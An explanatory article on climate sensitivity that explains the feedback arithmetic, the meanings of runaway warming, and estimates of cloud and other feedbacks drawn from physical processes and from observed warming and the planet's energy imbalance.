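# Climate sensitivity and the risk of extreme or runaway warming

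## Climate sensitivity, feedbacks and three meanings of runaway warming

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature after the carbon dioxide (CO2) in the atmosphere doubles. The best current estimate is about 3 °C. The choice of a doubling is mostly tradition, but it is convenient because each doubling traps roughly the same amount of extra heat, so a single number converts a change in CO2 into an eventual change in temperature.

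Researchers have spent more than four decades trying to narrow the estimate of climate sensitivity. They can now exclude low values with some confidence, but high values with much less. Some economists and writers on catastrophic risk argue that the high values deserve more attention than their probability alone would suggest. A further worry is that warming could at some point begin to drive itself. This is usually called "runaway warming", a poor name because people use it for at least three different things, which need different physical conditions and end at very different temperatures. One short equation is enough to distinguish them.

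### The energy balance

Almost all the energy that enters or leaves the Earth does so as radiation. Averaged over the globe and the year, about 340 watts per square metre (W/m²) of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Clouds, air and ground reflect about 100 W/m² of this, and the planet emits about 239 W/m² as heat, according to *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The remainder, about 0.7 W/m², is the energy imbalance, the heat that the planet is gaining, most of which goes into the ocean.

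A warm body radiates more than a cool one, and this keeps the climate steady. If the planet absorbs more than it emits, it warms until emission catches up. A blackbody that emits 240 W/m² has a temperature of 255 K, or −18 °C. The Earth's surface is about 33 °C warmer than that because greenhouse gases absorb most of the heat rising from the ground, and the heat that does reach space comes on average from cold air several kilometres up. When CO2 increases, less heat escapes at any given surface temperature, so the surface has to warm to restore the balance.

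Radiative forcing (F) is a change in the energy balance imposed from outside, in watts per square metre. For doubled CO2, Forster and colleagues put it at 3.93 W/m², give or take about half a watt; the examples below use 4.0. A feedback is a response to warming that itself alters the balance. Warmer air holds more water vapour, for instance, and water vapour is a greenhouse gas. The feedback parameter (λ) adds up all such responses, including the increase in emission, and gives the change in net incoming energy per degree of warming. With N for the energy imbalance and ΔT for the warming:

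N = F + λΔT

In a stable climate λ is negative, so that each degree of warming reduces the net inflow. Gyuleva, Knutti and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical noise and missing forcing limit estimates of Earth's feedback*, compare it to a restoring force. At the moment CO2 doubles there has been no warming yet and N equals F. As the surface warms, the term λΔT cancels more and more of the forcing. When it has cancelled all of it, N is zero and the warming stops, at

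ECS = −F/λ

where ECS stands for equilibrium climate sensitivity.

A surface at 288 K emits about 5.4 W/m² more for each degree it warms, and roughly 60% of that escapes to space. If this extra emission were the planet's only response to warming, λ would be about −3.2 W/m² per °C, and the 4.0 W/m² forcing from doubled CO2 would cause 4.0/3.2, or 1.25 °C, of warming, a figure that is not controversial. The other feedbacks, mainly from water vapour, ice and clouds, together push λ towards zero. At λ = −1.3 the warming is about 3.1 °C, and at λ = −0.8 it is 5 °C.

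### Amplifying without running away

The same arithmetic can be written using the feedback factor (f), the share of the final warming that comes from feedbacks other than the basic thermal emission. If the final warming is 3.1 °C and the planet would have warmed by 1.25 °C without these feedbacks, they account for the other 1.85 °C or so, and f is about 0.59. The final warming is the no-feedback warming multiplied by the gain, 1/(1−f).

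| Feedback parameter λ (W/m² per °C) | Feedback factor f | Gain 1/(1−f) | Warming from doubled CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 °C |
| −1.3 | 0.59 | 2.5 | 3.1 °C |
| −0.8 | 0.75 | 4 | 5 °C |
| −0.32 | 0.9 | 10 | 12.5 °C |

One can picture the gain as a series of rounds. The CO2 warms the planet by 1.25 °C; that warming adds water vapour and melts ice, which brings another 0.74 °C; that brings 0.44 °C, then 0.26 °C, and so on. The real climate does not warm in separate rounds, but the sum is correct. Each round is smaller than the last, and the total settles at 3.1 °C. A positive feedback can therefore amplify warming without making it endless. The sum would grow without limit only if each round were at least as large as the last, which means f of 1 or more and λ of zero or above. Forster and colleagues judge it virtually certain that λ is negative in the present climate. From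 the physics of the individual feedbacks, they estimate it at −1.16, which corresponds to a gain of about 2.8.

In the table, moving λ from −1.3 to −0.8 adds 1.9 °C, while moving it by nearly the same amount again, to −0.32, adds 7.5 °C. This asymmetry is one source of the long upper tail in estimates of sensitivity.

The formula becomes unreliable as f gets very close to 1. *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019) defines the gain only where the feedback factors do not sum to 1. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, argue that the infinite warming at f = 1 is a mathematical mistake that comes from assuming λ stays the same however much the planet warms. If the response curves a little, so that at equilibrium F = −λΔT + a(ΔT)², the warming at f = 1, where λ is zero, is the square root of F/a. With F = 4.0 and an arbitrary a of 0.1, that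 is 6.3 °C, which is large but finite.

This objection to the formula is sound, but it is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on a being positive, meaning that the planet sheds heat more effectively the warmer it gets. If a is negative, feedbacks amplify warming more strongly as the planet warms. With λ = −0.8 again, doubling CO2 causes 6.7 °C of warming instead of 5 °C if a = −0.03. If a = −0.05, the equation has no solution, so the climate would have to move to a quite different state. These values of a are only illustrative, but Forster and colleagues conclude, with medium confidence, that λ moves towards zero as the planet warms, as it would if a were negative.

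### Four measures of sensitivity

How much warming a doubling of atmospheric CO2 causes depends on how long one waits and which of the Earth's responses one counts. Climate scientists use four measures of this warming.

| Measure | Meaning | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) | Eventual warming from doubled CO2, with ice sheets and vegetation fixed | Warming over several centuries if CO2 stays at a steady level |
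| Effective sensitivity (S) | An estimate of ECS from the feedbacks acting in the first 150 years after a CO2 increase | Comparing different kinds of evidence; warming by 2100 under high emissions |
| Transient climate response (TCR) | Warming at the moment CO2 doubles, when it rises 1% a year (about 70 years) | Warming over the next few decades, while CO2 is still rising |
| Earth system sensitivity | Warming from doubled CO2 once ice sheets and vegetation have also responded, over thousands of years | Interpreting ancient climates; the very long-run result of a lasting CO2 increase |

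ECS is the oldest of these and what people usually mean by "climate sensitivity". The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), written by a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney, put it near 3 °C with a probable error of 1.5 °C either way, which gave the familiar range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The IPCC's 2021 assessment kept the estimate of 3 °C and gave a likely range (at least two chances in three) of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range (at least nine in ten) of 2 to 5 °C. The IPCC had only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5 °C.

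The definition of climate sensitivity has changed slightly since Charney's panel, which held vegetation fixed. Forster and colleagues let vegetation, natural aerosols and some gases other than CO2 change, and exclude only changes in the ice sheets. They find that the added feedbacks nearly cancel, so the central estimate stays the same, but its uncertainty changes.

Modellers use S because a full climate model needs more than a thousand simulated years to reach equilibrium, which makes ECS slow to compute. To estimate S, they abruptly quadruple CO2, run the model for 150 years, plot the energy imbalance against the warming, and extend a straight line to the point where the imbalance would be zero. S is half the warming at that point, because a quadrupling is two doublings. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues chose S as their main measure in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple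 Lines of Evidence* (2020), partly because in models it tracks warming by the end of this century under high emissions more closely than TCR does.

The straight line is an approximation because λ is not constant. According to Gyuleva and colleagues, λ varies with the kind of forcing, the temperature of the climate, and where on the ocean surface the warming occurs. In the long model runs that Sherwood and colleagues examined, every model ended up warmer than its straight line had predicted, by a median of 17% at quadrupled CO2. The gap is smaller for a single doubling, because the second doubling warms the planet somewhat more than the first. Sherwood and colleagues estimate that ECS is on average 6% above S, with an uncertainty of 20% either way. ECS could be much higher than S but is very unlikely to be much lower.

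TCR is smaller than ECS because the ocean warms slowly. The IPCC's best estimate of TCR is 1.8 °C, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C. In the energy equation, with F = 4.0 and λ = −1.3, a warming of 1.8 °C cancels about 2.3 W/m² of the forcing. The other 1.7 W/m² still flows in, nearly all of it into the ocean. The foreword to the National Research Council report called the ocean a "great and ponderous flywheel", and the panel warned that the delay could last decades, so a large warming might already be unavoidable before anyone could detect it.

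In *Target Atmospheric CO2*, Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2008) calculate Earth system sensitivity from a no-feedback warming of 1.2 °C. Fast feedbacks, with a combined factor of 0.6, raise this to 3 °C. As ice sheets slowly retreat, they expose darker ground, which adds 0.2 to the feedback factor. The total of 0.8 multiplies the no-feedback warming by 5, giving 6 °C. This figure holds for climates between the ice ages and an ice-free Antarctica; the extra 0.2 no longer applies once the ice has gone.

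The 3 °C and 6 °C figures, like ECS, S and TCR, are for a given amount of CO2 in the atmosphere. If warming makes soils or the ocean release carbon, or absorb less of it, the added CO2 counts as further forcing and does not change the sensitivity. Estimates of the warming from a given amount of emissions therefore have to include this carbon-cycle feedback separately. The term Earth system sensitivity is used more loosely, and Sherwood and colleagues count changes in the carbon cycle among its slow processes.

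### What people mean by "runaway"

Some of the confusion comes from the scientific literature. Hansen and colleagues write that a feedback factor near 1 implies "a runaway climate instability", and explain a few pages later why most such instabilities stop.

**Strong amplification** is the mildest of the three meanings of runaway warming. λ is negative but close to zero, f is below 1, and a modest forcing produces a large warming that eventually stops. Warming of 5 °C or even 12.5 °C for doubled CO2 would fall in this category. Such warming could be catastrophic for people, but it is still proportional to the forcing, so lower emissions would lead to less warming. It does not require a threshold, and lowering CO2 would in time bring the temperature back down.

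**A hothouse** is a proposed stable climate, several degrees or more above today's, from which the planet would not soon return. Warming towards it would sustain itself for a while and then stop. This could happen if λ turned positive over some range of temperatures and became negative again above it. Zaliapin and Ghil analyze a simple model with this structure on the cold side. It has two stable climates, the present one and a frozen "snowball" Earth, with an unstable balance point between them, about 10 °C below the present. A planet that cools past that point keeps cooling without any further push, because growing ice reflects more sunlight, until it reaches the snowball. The hothouse hypothesis needs a similar pair of stable climates on the warm side, which their model does not contain.

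The other way is through carbon release, and λ can stay negative throughout. If each degree of warming releases enough carbon to add c W/m² of forcing, the equation becomes N = F + (λ + c)ΔT. With λ = −1.3, warming sustains itself once c exceeds 1.3 W/m² per degree. At 4.0 W/m² per doubling, each further degree would have to raise atmospheric CO2 by about a quarter of its level at that point, for as long as the warming sustained itself. Hansen and colleagues estimate from the swings of the ice ages that greenhouse gases have a feedback factor of about 0.2, roughly half of what self-sustaining warming would require. Adding this to the 0.59 in the table above would double the eventual warming, but it would still level off at about 6 °C.

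Hansen and colleagues put the total feedback factor for the ice ages, including ice sheets and greenhouse gases, at 0.9 or more. With feedbacks that strong, small changes in the Earth's orbit were enough to set off very large temperature swings. The swings still ended, because some feedbacks stop, for example once an ice sheet has melted, and others weaken as the climate changes. Hansen and colleagues caution that the ice-age values may not hold in warmer climates. Forster and colleagues have low confidence in any answer to whether abrupt, hard-to-reverse shifts of the whole planet exist, or at what temperature they would begin.

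**A runaway greenhouse** is the literal case. In a hot enough atmosphere, water vapour blocks so much outgoing heat that emission to space reaches a limit and no longer rises as the surface warms. This removes the restoring force that kept λ below zero. If the planet absorbs more energy from sunlight than it can emit at this limit, it cannot reach a new balance at any temperature at which oceans can exist, and the surface keeps heating until they have evaporated. Water vapour alone sustains this warming, without any carbon release. Hansen and colleagues say that Venus has been through a runaway greenhouse, and describe the state as irreversible.

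## Evidence from physical processes: water vapour, ice and clouds

One way to estimate the feedback parameter λ is to work out each feedback separately and add them up. This uses only physics and observations of the present climate, not the record of past warming or evidence from ancient climates, so it gives a largely separate estimate of sensitivity.

Each feedback is the product of two quantities. Take some property x of the air or the surface, such as humidity or snow cover. The first quantity is how much the energy imbalance N changes for a given change in x, and the second is how much x changes for each degree of warming:

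λₓ = (∂N/∂x) × (dx/dT)

Physicists can accurately calculate how a given change in water vapour, ice or clouds affects radiation, because they know well how radiation passes through gases, droplets and ice. Estimating how much each of these changes as the planet warms is harder. Researchers use theory, satellite records, global climate models (which divide the atmosphere into boxes, typically around 100 km wide) and much finer simulations of small patches of sky. Sherwood and colleagues weighed this evidence for each feedback and gave a central value with a standard deviation. The true value has roughly two chances in three of lying within one standard deviation of the central value. The values below are theirs unless another source is named, in W/m² per °C. A positive value moves λ towards zero and so amplifies warming.

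### Thermal emission

The Planck feedback, the extra heat that a warmer planet radiates, is the only strongly stabilising feedback. It is defined for an idealised case in which the surface and the whole depth of the atmosphere warm by the same amount and nothing else changes. A rough estimate from the surface temperature T is −4εσT³, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and ε is the fraction of surface emission that escapes to space, about 60%. This gives about −3.3 W m⁻² K⁻¹. Global models, which also account for where the warming occurs and how much cloud and water vapour lies above it, give −3.2 and differ from one another by only about 0.04. Sherwood and colleagues adopted −3.20 ± 0.10.

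### Water vapour and the temperature of the upper air

Warmer air can hold more water vapour, about 7% more for each degree Celsius. Air is usually not saturated, but observations of seasonal, year-to-year and longer-term changes all show that relative humidity (the vapour present as a share of the maximum) changes little as temperature rises, so the amount of vapour increases nearly as fast as the maximum. The added vapour absorbs heat radiated from the surface and re-emits it from higher, colder air, so less heat reaches space. Vapour in the middle and upper troposphere (the lowest layer of the atmosphere) matters most, because vapour and cloud higher up mask the effect of vapour added near the ground.

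A second effect partly offsets this one. The lapse rate is the rate at which air cools with height. In the tropics, rising moist air releases heat as its vapour condenses, and warmer air carries more vapour, so the upper air warms more than the surface does. This warmer upper air radiates more heat to space, which is a stabilising feedback. Near the poles, cold, dense air lies close to the ground and mixes little with the air above, so the warming stays near the surface and the planet sheds less heat than it would if the whole column had warmed. The tropical effect is larger in the global average, so the lapse-rate feedback is negative.

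Global models disagree noticeably about the water-vapour and lapse-rate feedbacks, but the disagreements mostly cancel. The heat that escapes to space depends mainly on near-surface temperature and relative humidity, and relative humidity hardly changes, so a model with a strong lapse-rate feedback tends to have a strong water-vapour feedback too. Sherwood and colleagues treated the two as a single term of +1.15 ± 0.15. Published averages range from 0.9 to 1.4, which is wider than the spread among models within any one study, so much of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences in how researchers calculate radiation.

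If λ included only thermal emission and this term, it would be −2.05, and the 4.0 W/m² of forcing from doubled CO2 would cause 1.95 °C of warming.

### Snow and ice

Snow and sea ice reflect much more sunlight than the ground or water beneath them. As they shrink, the surface absorbs more sunlight and warms further. The strength of this feedback depends on how much snow and ice disappear per degree of warming, how much brighter they are than the surface beneath, and the clouds overhead, since sunlight reflected by the surface has to cross the atmosphere twice to return to space.

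Satellite records of year-to-year variation and global models both put the snow and ice feedback at about +0.30. Spring snowmelt provides a further test, because models that lose snow quickly in spring also tend to lose it quickly under long-term warming, and satellites can measure the spring loss directly. Between 1979 and 2008 the Arctic lost ice faster than a value of 0.30 would suggest, although some of that may have been natural variation. But many models have too little liquid cloud over the Arctic in summer, so too much sunlight reaches the surface and they overestimate the feedback. Sherwood and colleagues kept the central value and doubled the uncertainty, to ±0.15. The feedback must weaken as the planet warms, because there is less snow and ice left to lose.

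With this term λ is −1.75, and the warming from doubled CO2 is 2.3 °C.

Two smaller groups of processes widen the uncertainty without changing the central estimate. The first is the response of the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather. Extra water vapour there would add about 0.15, but changes in the layer's temperature offset this almost exactly in models. The second group covers ozone, dust, sea salt and natural sulphur emissions. Individual studies have found effects of 0.1 to 0.2 for some of these, with no consistent sign. The assessment gives both groups a value of zero, with an uncertainty of 0.10 for the first and 0.15 for the second.

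### Why clouds are the hard part

Clouds reflect sunlight, which cools the planet, and absorb heat rising from below, which warms it. Thick low clouds mostly cool the planet because they are bright and their tops are nearly as warm as the sea beneath, so they emit almost as much heat to space as the sea would. High, thin clouds have cold tops that emit little heat, so their warming effect is larger. Averaged over the globe, clouds have a net cooling effect of about 20 W/m².

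The cloud feedback depends on how this total changes with warming. The central estimate for all clouds, +0.45 W/m² per °C, means that each degree of warming reduces the 20 W/m² by only about 2%, but this is enough to raise the warming from doubled CO2 from 2.3 °C to 3.1 °C. A climate model therefore has to get cloud changes right to within a percent or so. However, the air motions that form many clouds are only tens or hundreds of metres across and fit inside one of the model's boxes. Modellers replace them with simplified formulas, and different formulas produce different results.

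Sherwood and colleagues split the problem by type of cloud.

| What warming does to the clouds | Feedback (W/m² per °C) | Effect on the energy balance |
|---|---|---|
| High clouds rise | +0.20 ± 0.10 | Cloud tops stay cold and emit little more heat |
| Tropical storm anvils shrink | −0.20 ± 0.20 | More heat escapes, slightly outweighing the extra sunlight absorbed |
| Low cloud over tropical oceans decreases | +0.25 ± 0.16 | Less sunlight reflected |
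| Low cloud over mid-latitude oceans decreases | +0.12 ± 0.12 | Less sunlight reflected |
| Cloud over land decreases | +0.08 ± 0.08 | Less sunlight reflected |
| Ice gives way to droplets in low clouds nearer the poles | 0.00 ± 0.10 | Brighter clouds, with other changes offsetting this |
| All clouds | +0.45 ± 0.33 | |

### High clouds

The rise of high clouds is the best understood of these changes. Tropical storms can push air up only as far as the level where the surrounding air is still losing heat by radiation, because that heat loss keeps the air unstable enough to overturn. Most of this radiation comes from water vapour, and air below a certain temperature holds too little vapour to radiate much. Storm tops therefore form at roughly the same temperature. When the planet warms, that temperature occurs at a higher altitude, and the clouds rise with it. The surface is then hotter, but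 the cloud tops are about as cold as before and radiate hardly any more heat, so the planet loses less energy than it would if the clouds had stayed at the same height and warmed with the air around them.

All current global models simulate high clouds rising as the climate warms, and so do finer-resolution models that represent storms directly. Satellites also show these clouds rising in warm years. One satellite estimate of the long-term feedback was 0.35 ± 0.20, but it used only seven years of data and relied on a single climate model to convert short-term changes into long-term ones. Sherwood and colleagues used the models' average of 0.20.

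Storms spread out at the top into broad sheets of cloud called anvils, which reflect a lot of sunlight and trap a lot of heat. The two effects nearly cancel, so a small error in estimating either can reverse the sign of the net effect. In 2001, Richard Lindzen and colleagues proposed that anvils would shrink in area so much in a warmer world that the extra heat escaping would strongly limit global warming. They compared this to the iris of an eye opening. Anvils may well shrink somewhat, because warming makes the upper air more stable, which weakens the outflow from storms. But the best satellite measurements show that the planet also absorbs more sunlight when anvils shrink, and the net cooling is about a tenth of what Lindzen's group suggested.

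The −0.20 is probably the least well supported value in the table. Sherwood and colleagues did not trust global models on this point, fine-scale models gave conflicting answers, and the value rests mainly on one satellite analysis of year-to-year variation. Later research has tended to find that changes in anvil area have an effect close to zero, but changes in anvil thickness remain poorly understood. If the true value were zero and the other entries were correct, λ would be −1.10 and doubled CO2 would cause 3.6 °C of warming.

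### Low clouds over the oceans

Low clouds cover large parts of the subtropical oceans, for example off California and Peru. They form in a shallow layer of moist air under a lid of warm, dry air, called an inversion. The cloud tops cool by radiating heat upwards. The cooled air sinks and stirs the layer, which brings up moisture from the sea and sustains the clouds. The stirring also pulls some dry air down through the lid, and this evaporates some of the cloud.

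Warming changes this balance in several ways:

- Warmer air needs more vapour to stay saturated, so the gap in moisture between the cloud layer and the dry air above it grows. Each parcel of dry air mixed in evaporates more cloud. This is the largest effect, and it reduces cloud.
- The upper air warms more than the sea, which strengthens the lid. A stronger lid keeps moisture in and favours cloud.
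- The slow sinking of air over these regions weakens. That lets the cloud layer stay deeper and also favours cloud.

Researchers have compared these effects using large-eddy simulations, which represent a few kilometres of sky on a grid fine enough to calculate the turbulence directly (about 10 m for this kind of cloud). In most of these simulations the loss outweighs the gains, but the mechanism is not entirely settled. In *Positive Low Cloud Feedback Primarily Caused by Increasing Longwave Radiation*, Ogura, Webb and Lock traced most of the low-cloud loss in one global climate model to the extra heat radiated by a warmer sea surface, which warms and dries the air below the cloud tops.

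Satellite observations allow a check that does not depend on simulating the turbulence. Low clouds adjust within hours or days to the sea below and the air above, so ordinary weather provides many thousands of natural experiments. Researchers use these to measure how much cloud changes per degree of sea warming with the strength of the lid held constant, and how much it changes as the lid strengthens with sea temperature held constant. They then multiply each effect by the change in sea temperature or lid strength that climate models project under global warming, and add the results. A 2017 review by Stephen Klein and colleagues found that the effect of a warmer sea clearly outweighs that of a stronger lid. The feedback was 0.3 to 1.7 W/m² per °C over the regions concerned, about the same range as in the large-eddy simulations. These regions cover about a quarter of the globe, so the central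 value of 1.0 becomes 0.25 in the global average. Sherwood and colleagues adopted this value and raised the uncertainty from 0.11 to 0.16, because neither method observes long-term climate change directly.

The satellite relations have also revealed an error in many global models. Breul, Ceppi and Nowack (2025), in *The importance of stratocumulus clouds for projected warming patterns and circulation changes*, note that recent analyses suggest most of them understate how strongly these cloud decks respond. *Km-scale coupled simulation and model–observation SST trend discrepancy* reports that, in a model with grid cells only kilometres wide, the link between cloud and sea temperature was 33% weaker than observed but still stronger than in most standard models. If this bias carries over to long-term warming, models with weak low-cloud feedback are less believable than those with strong feedback.

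The weak point of the method is its second step, because the result depends on predicting the pattern of warming correctly. Between 1980 and 2015 the western Pacific warmed while the eastern Pacific, where the low cloud is, barely did. The temperature inversion that acts as a lid over the eastern ocean strengthened, and low cloud there increased even as the planet warmed. Satellites have since shown a marked decline in low cloud globally. *New ACP Letter* (2026), a summary of a paper in Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics, attributes the decline mostly to human influence and describes it as consistent with earlier estimates of how clouds respond.

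Low cloud over mid-latitude oceans probably declines for similar reasons, though the evidence is thinner. Storm tracks are also moving towards the poles, where there is less sunlight for their clouds to reflect. This shift has only a small warming effect, much less than scientists once expected, because low cloud fills in the regions that the higher storm clouds leave. Cloud also declines over land, which warms faster than the ocean. Evaporation and moist sea air do not supply enough extra moisture to match the warming, so relative humidity falls and less cloud forms.

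### The Caltech and Google simulations

Until recently, large-eddy studies of low cloud covered at most a few hundred cases. Chammas, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *High-resolution simulations reveal positive global warming feedback from Pacific low clouds*, ran thousands, using Google's specialised AI chips. They chose 500 places in the tropical Pacific where low cloud is common and took the large-scale weather for four months of the year from one global model. For each place and month they ran five cases: the present climate, a sea surface 4 °C warmer, quadrupled CO2 without warming, and 4 °C of warming combined with either doubled or quadrupled CO2. Each run covered a patch of sea 6 km square for five simulated days. They discarded runs in which cloud grew above 4 km, since it was no longer low cloud, leaving 7,083 of the 10,000.

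With 4 °C of warming alone, the low-cloud feedback was 0.14 W/m² per °C (95% range 0.02 to 0.25). The remaining cloud held more water, which made it brighter, but it covered less of the sea, and the loss of area had the larger effect.

Quadrupling CO2 changed clouds even when the sea did not warm. CO2 above a cloud deck sends heat back down onto it, so the cloud tops cool less, the air mixes less and the cloud thins. Because this happens without surface warming, climate scientists count it as part of the forcing F, not of λ. When the team combined 4 °C of warming with quadrupled CO2, the clouds no longer gained water from the warming, but they still lost area. The total response, divided by the 4 °C, rose to 0.43. With doubled CO2 it was 0.15, almost the same as for warming alone.

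In Caltech's *Low-Level Cloud Loss Amplifies Global Warming*, a news article on the study, co-author Tapio Schneider said that researchers can now confidently rule out a feedback that is zero or dampens warming. That is a fair judgement of all the evidence, but the 0.02 to 0.25 range alone does not establish it. The range reflects only variation among the sampled places and months, not errors shared by all the runs. Such errors could arise because one global model supplied all the weather, the sea warmed by the same amount everywhere, the number of cloud droplets stayed fixed, and the patches were too small for clouds to organise over larger distances.

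The feedback of 0.14 is a local value, in watts per square metre of the ocean patches studied, so it compares most directly with the 0.3 to 1.7 that Klein and colleagues found for tropical low-cloud regions, and it lies below that range. It is also a median. The mean, which matters for the planet's energy balance, is 0.28 because a small number of places responded very strongly. Chammas and colleagues preferred the median because it is less sensitive to outliers. They note that 0.14 is close to recent global estimates from observations, but call the agreement only suggestive because their simulations cover one ocean. Overall, the study is better evidence that the feedback is positive than that it is large.

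Another approach simulates the whole globe while still resolving the small eddies. *Resolving Low Cloud Feedbacks Globally with E3SM High-Res MMF* (2025) reports two five-year runs of such a model, one with present sea temperatures and one with seas 4 °C warmer. The change in sunlight reflected by clouds was 0.3 W/m² per °C, similar to that in ordinary global models. The largest losses of low cloud were over the same kind of cloud decks. Both projects warmed the sea uniformly, so neither tests how the feedback depends on the pattern of warming.

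### Droplets in place of ice

In cold clouds between about 40° and 70° latitude, much of the water is ice. Warming turns some of this ice to liquid, which cools the planet in two ways. The cloud becomes brighter, because the same amount of water reflects more sunlight as many small droplets than as a few large crystals. It also thickens, because liquid cloud loses less water as rain or snow.

Older global models had a strong cooling effect of this kind, partly because they misrepresented present-day clouds. Real clouds contain a lot of liquid water well below freezing point. Many models had too much ice and too little liquid in these clouds, so warming turned too much ice into liquid. The cooling effect was much weaker in experiments with more realistic amounts of liquid, and it is also weaker in some newer models. Two satellite analyses put the effect at −0.06 and +0.07, so Sherwood and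 colleagues settled on zero, with an uncertainty of 0.10.

This correction matters for the upper end of the range. An exaggerated cooling effect offsets too much of the warming from a model's other cloud feedbacks, so correcting it raises the model's sensitivity.

### From feedbacks to a range for S

The sum is −3.20 + 1.15 + 0.30 + 0.45 = −1.30. Sherwood and colleagues squared the individual standard deviations, added the squares and took the square root, which gives an uncertainty of 0.44. Clouds account for more than half of the total variance, but even if researchers knew the cloud feedback exactly, the uncertainty would fall only to about 0.30. High clouds contribute about as much to the cloud uncertainty as low clouds do, although low clouds have received more attention.

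Dividing the forcing of 4.0 ± 0.3 W/m² by this range of λ gives the sensitivity S. The median is 3.1 °C, and there is about a two-thirds chance that S lies between 2.3 and 4.6 °C. The upper limit is 1.5 °C above the median and the lower limit only 0.8 °C below it, although the uncertainty in λ is symmetric. Moving λ two standard deviations towards zero, to −0.42, gives a sensitivity of 9.5 °C, while moving it two standard deviations the other way gives 1.8 °C. The process evidence is therefore much better at excluding low sensitivity than high.

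Forster and colleagues, whose process-based λ is −1.16, get about 3.4 °C by the same division. The two assessments differ by about a third of the standard deviation in λ, so the difference is little help in judging which is right. The IPCC also judged in 2021 that cloud changes taken together will amplify warming and remain the most uncertain feedback.

The method of adding errors assumes that they are independent, but they may not be. Global models with a large forcing from CO2 tend to have weaker amplifying feedbacks, which narrows the spread of S in one generation of models by about 0.6 °C. Nobody fully understands this link, and it looks weaker in the newer models, so Sherwood and colleagues ignored it and accepted a wider range.

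Researchers can also estimate climate sensitivity without adding up feedbacks. They look for something measurable today, such as how strongly low cloud varies with sea temperature, that differs between climate models in step with the models' sensitivity. They then find the sensitivity that matches the real measurement. Sherwood and colleagues listed 17 such relationships, with central estimates from 2.8 to 4.1 °C, 12 of them above 3.4 °C. The higher values deserve limited weight because, with only a few dozen models and a very large number of things to measure, some relationships will appear by chance. When other researchers tested five of the relationships on a newer set of models, four had lost their predictive skill.

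Cai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits*, obtained a climate sensitivity of 3.02 °C by a different calculation, based on the average state of the present atmosphere. They inferred the combined amplification from how much heat the atmosphere now sends back to the surface, without working out how clouds, vapour and ice respond to warming. The agreement is therefore only weak evidence about clouds.

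### What this evidence cannot show

A sum of individual feedbacks leaves out any that researchers haven't identified. To look for missing ones, Sherwood and colleagues compared their total with satellite measurements of the whole planet's energy balance. Global temperature varies from year to year, largely because of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. If the planet loses more heat in a warm year, the size of the increase gives λ with every fast feedback included, known or not.

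The better studies of this kind gave −1.13 to −1.25, each with an uncertainty of about 0.5. These values are reassuringly close to −1.30, but the test is imprecise. In one analysis the estimate for 2001 to 2013 was −1.18, and adding two more years changed it to −0.27, which taken literally would mean almost 15 °C of warming from doubled CO2. Errors of this size could easily hide a missing feedback of +0.3, which would raise S from 3.1 to 4.0 °C. Sherwood and colleagues reasoned that possible missing feedbacks should widen their range and the satellite check should narrow it, but they could not quantify either effect, so they left the range unchanged. The check also works only for processes that respond within a year or so, so it would barely detect a slow change in vegetation or in natural particles from the ocean.

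The other gap is that satellites can only measure how clouds vary with sea temperature under present conditions, and researchers have to assume that the same relations hold in a climate several degrees warmer. Models offer some support for this, since their year-to-year feedbacks broadly resemble their long-term ones, but the support is weaker for climates further from the present. In simulations by Chammas and colleagues, clouds under warming with doubled CO2 behaved almost as they did under warming alone, while at quadrupled CO2 the response was about three times as large, which observations of today's clouds could not have revealed. In some earlier large-eddy simulations, cloud decks break up at roughly quadrupled CO2.

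## Evidence from measured warming and the planet's energy imbalance

Past warming gives a separate estimate of sensitivity. People have added greenhouse gases and other pollutants to the air since the eighteenth century, thermometers have recorded global temperature since the nineteenth, and ocean floats and satellites now measure how much heat the planet is still gaining. An estimate based on these quantities includes every feedback that has acted so far, even any that nobody has identified. Its weaknesses differ from those of the process evidence. Nobody knows accurately how much air pollution has cooled the planet, and the oceans have warmed in an uneven pattern that may not last.

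### The energy-budget estimate

Let Δ stand for the change between a base period, usually in the late nineteenth century, and recent years. The energy equation then becomes

ΔN = ΔF + λΔT

and rearranging it gives λ = (ΔN − ΔF)/ΔT. Because S is −F₂ₓ/λ, where F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled CO2,

S = F₂ₓ × ΔT / (ΔF − ΔN)

The denominator, ΔF − ΔN, is the part of the forcing that the warming so far has cancelled. If 1 °C of warming has cancelled 1.3 W/m² and feedbacks stay the same, cancelling the 3.93 W/m² from a doubling of CO₂ will take about 3 °C.

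The latest inputs come from Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, an annual update that follows the IPCC's methods. Human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C in 2025, relative to 1850–1900. The total human forcing in 2025, relative to 1750, was 3.10 W/m². The energy imbalance averaged 1.12 W/m² over 2013–2025. With the IPCC's value for doubled CO2,

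S = 3.93 × 1.37 / (3.10 − 1.12) = 2.7 °C

These inputs are from slightly different dates, which affects the estimate. The forcing rose by 0.13 W/m² between 2024 and 2025, and 0.11 W/m² of that came from a drop in smoke from fires, which a single bad fire season can reverse. Using the 2024 forcing gives a sensitivity of 2.9 °C. Centring the inputs on about 2020 gives 3.1 °C, with average warming of 1.26 °C over 2016–2025, the IPCC's forcing of 2.72 W/m² for 2019, and the same imbalance.

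The starting dates also differ: forcing is measured from 1750 and warming from 1850–1900. The supplement to the update, Forster (2026), lists a CO2 concentration of 278.4 parts per million in 1750 and 285.6 in 1850. That rise adds about 0.14 W/m² of forcing, and removing it raises the first estimate from 2.7 to 2.9 °C. Any imbalance that already existed in the late nineteenth century would lower the estimate, because the formula uses the change in imbalance, not its present level. Reasonable choices therefore put the central estimate at roughly 2.7 to 3.1 °C.

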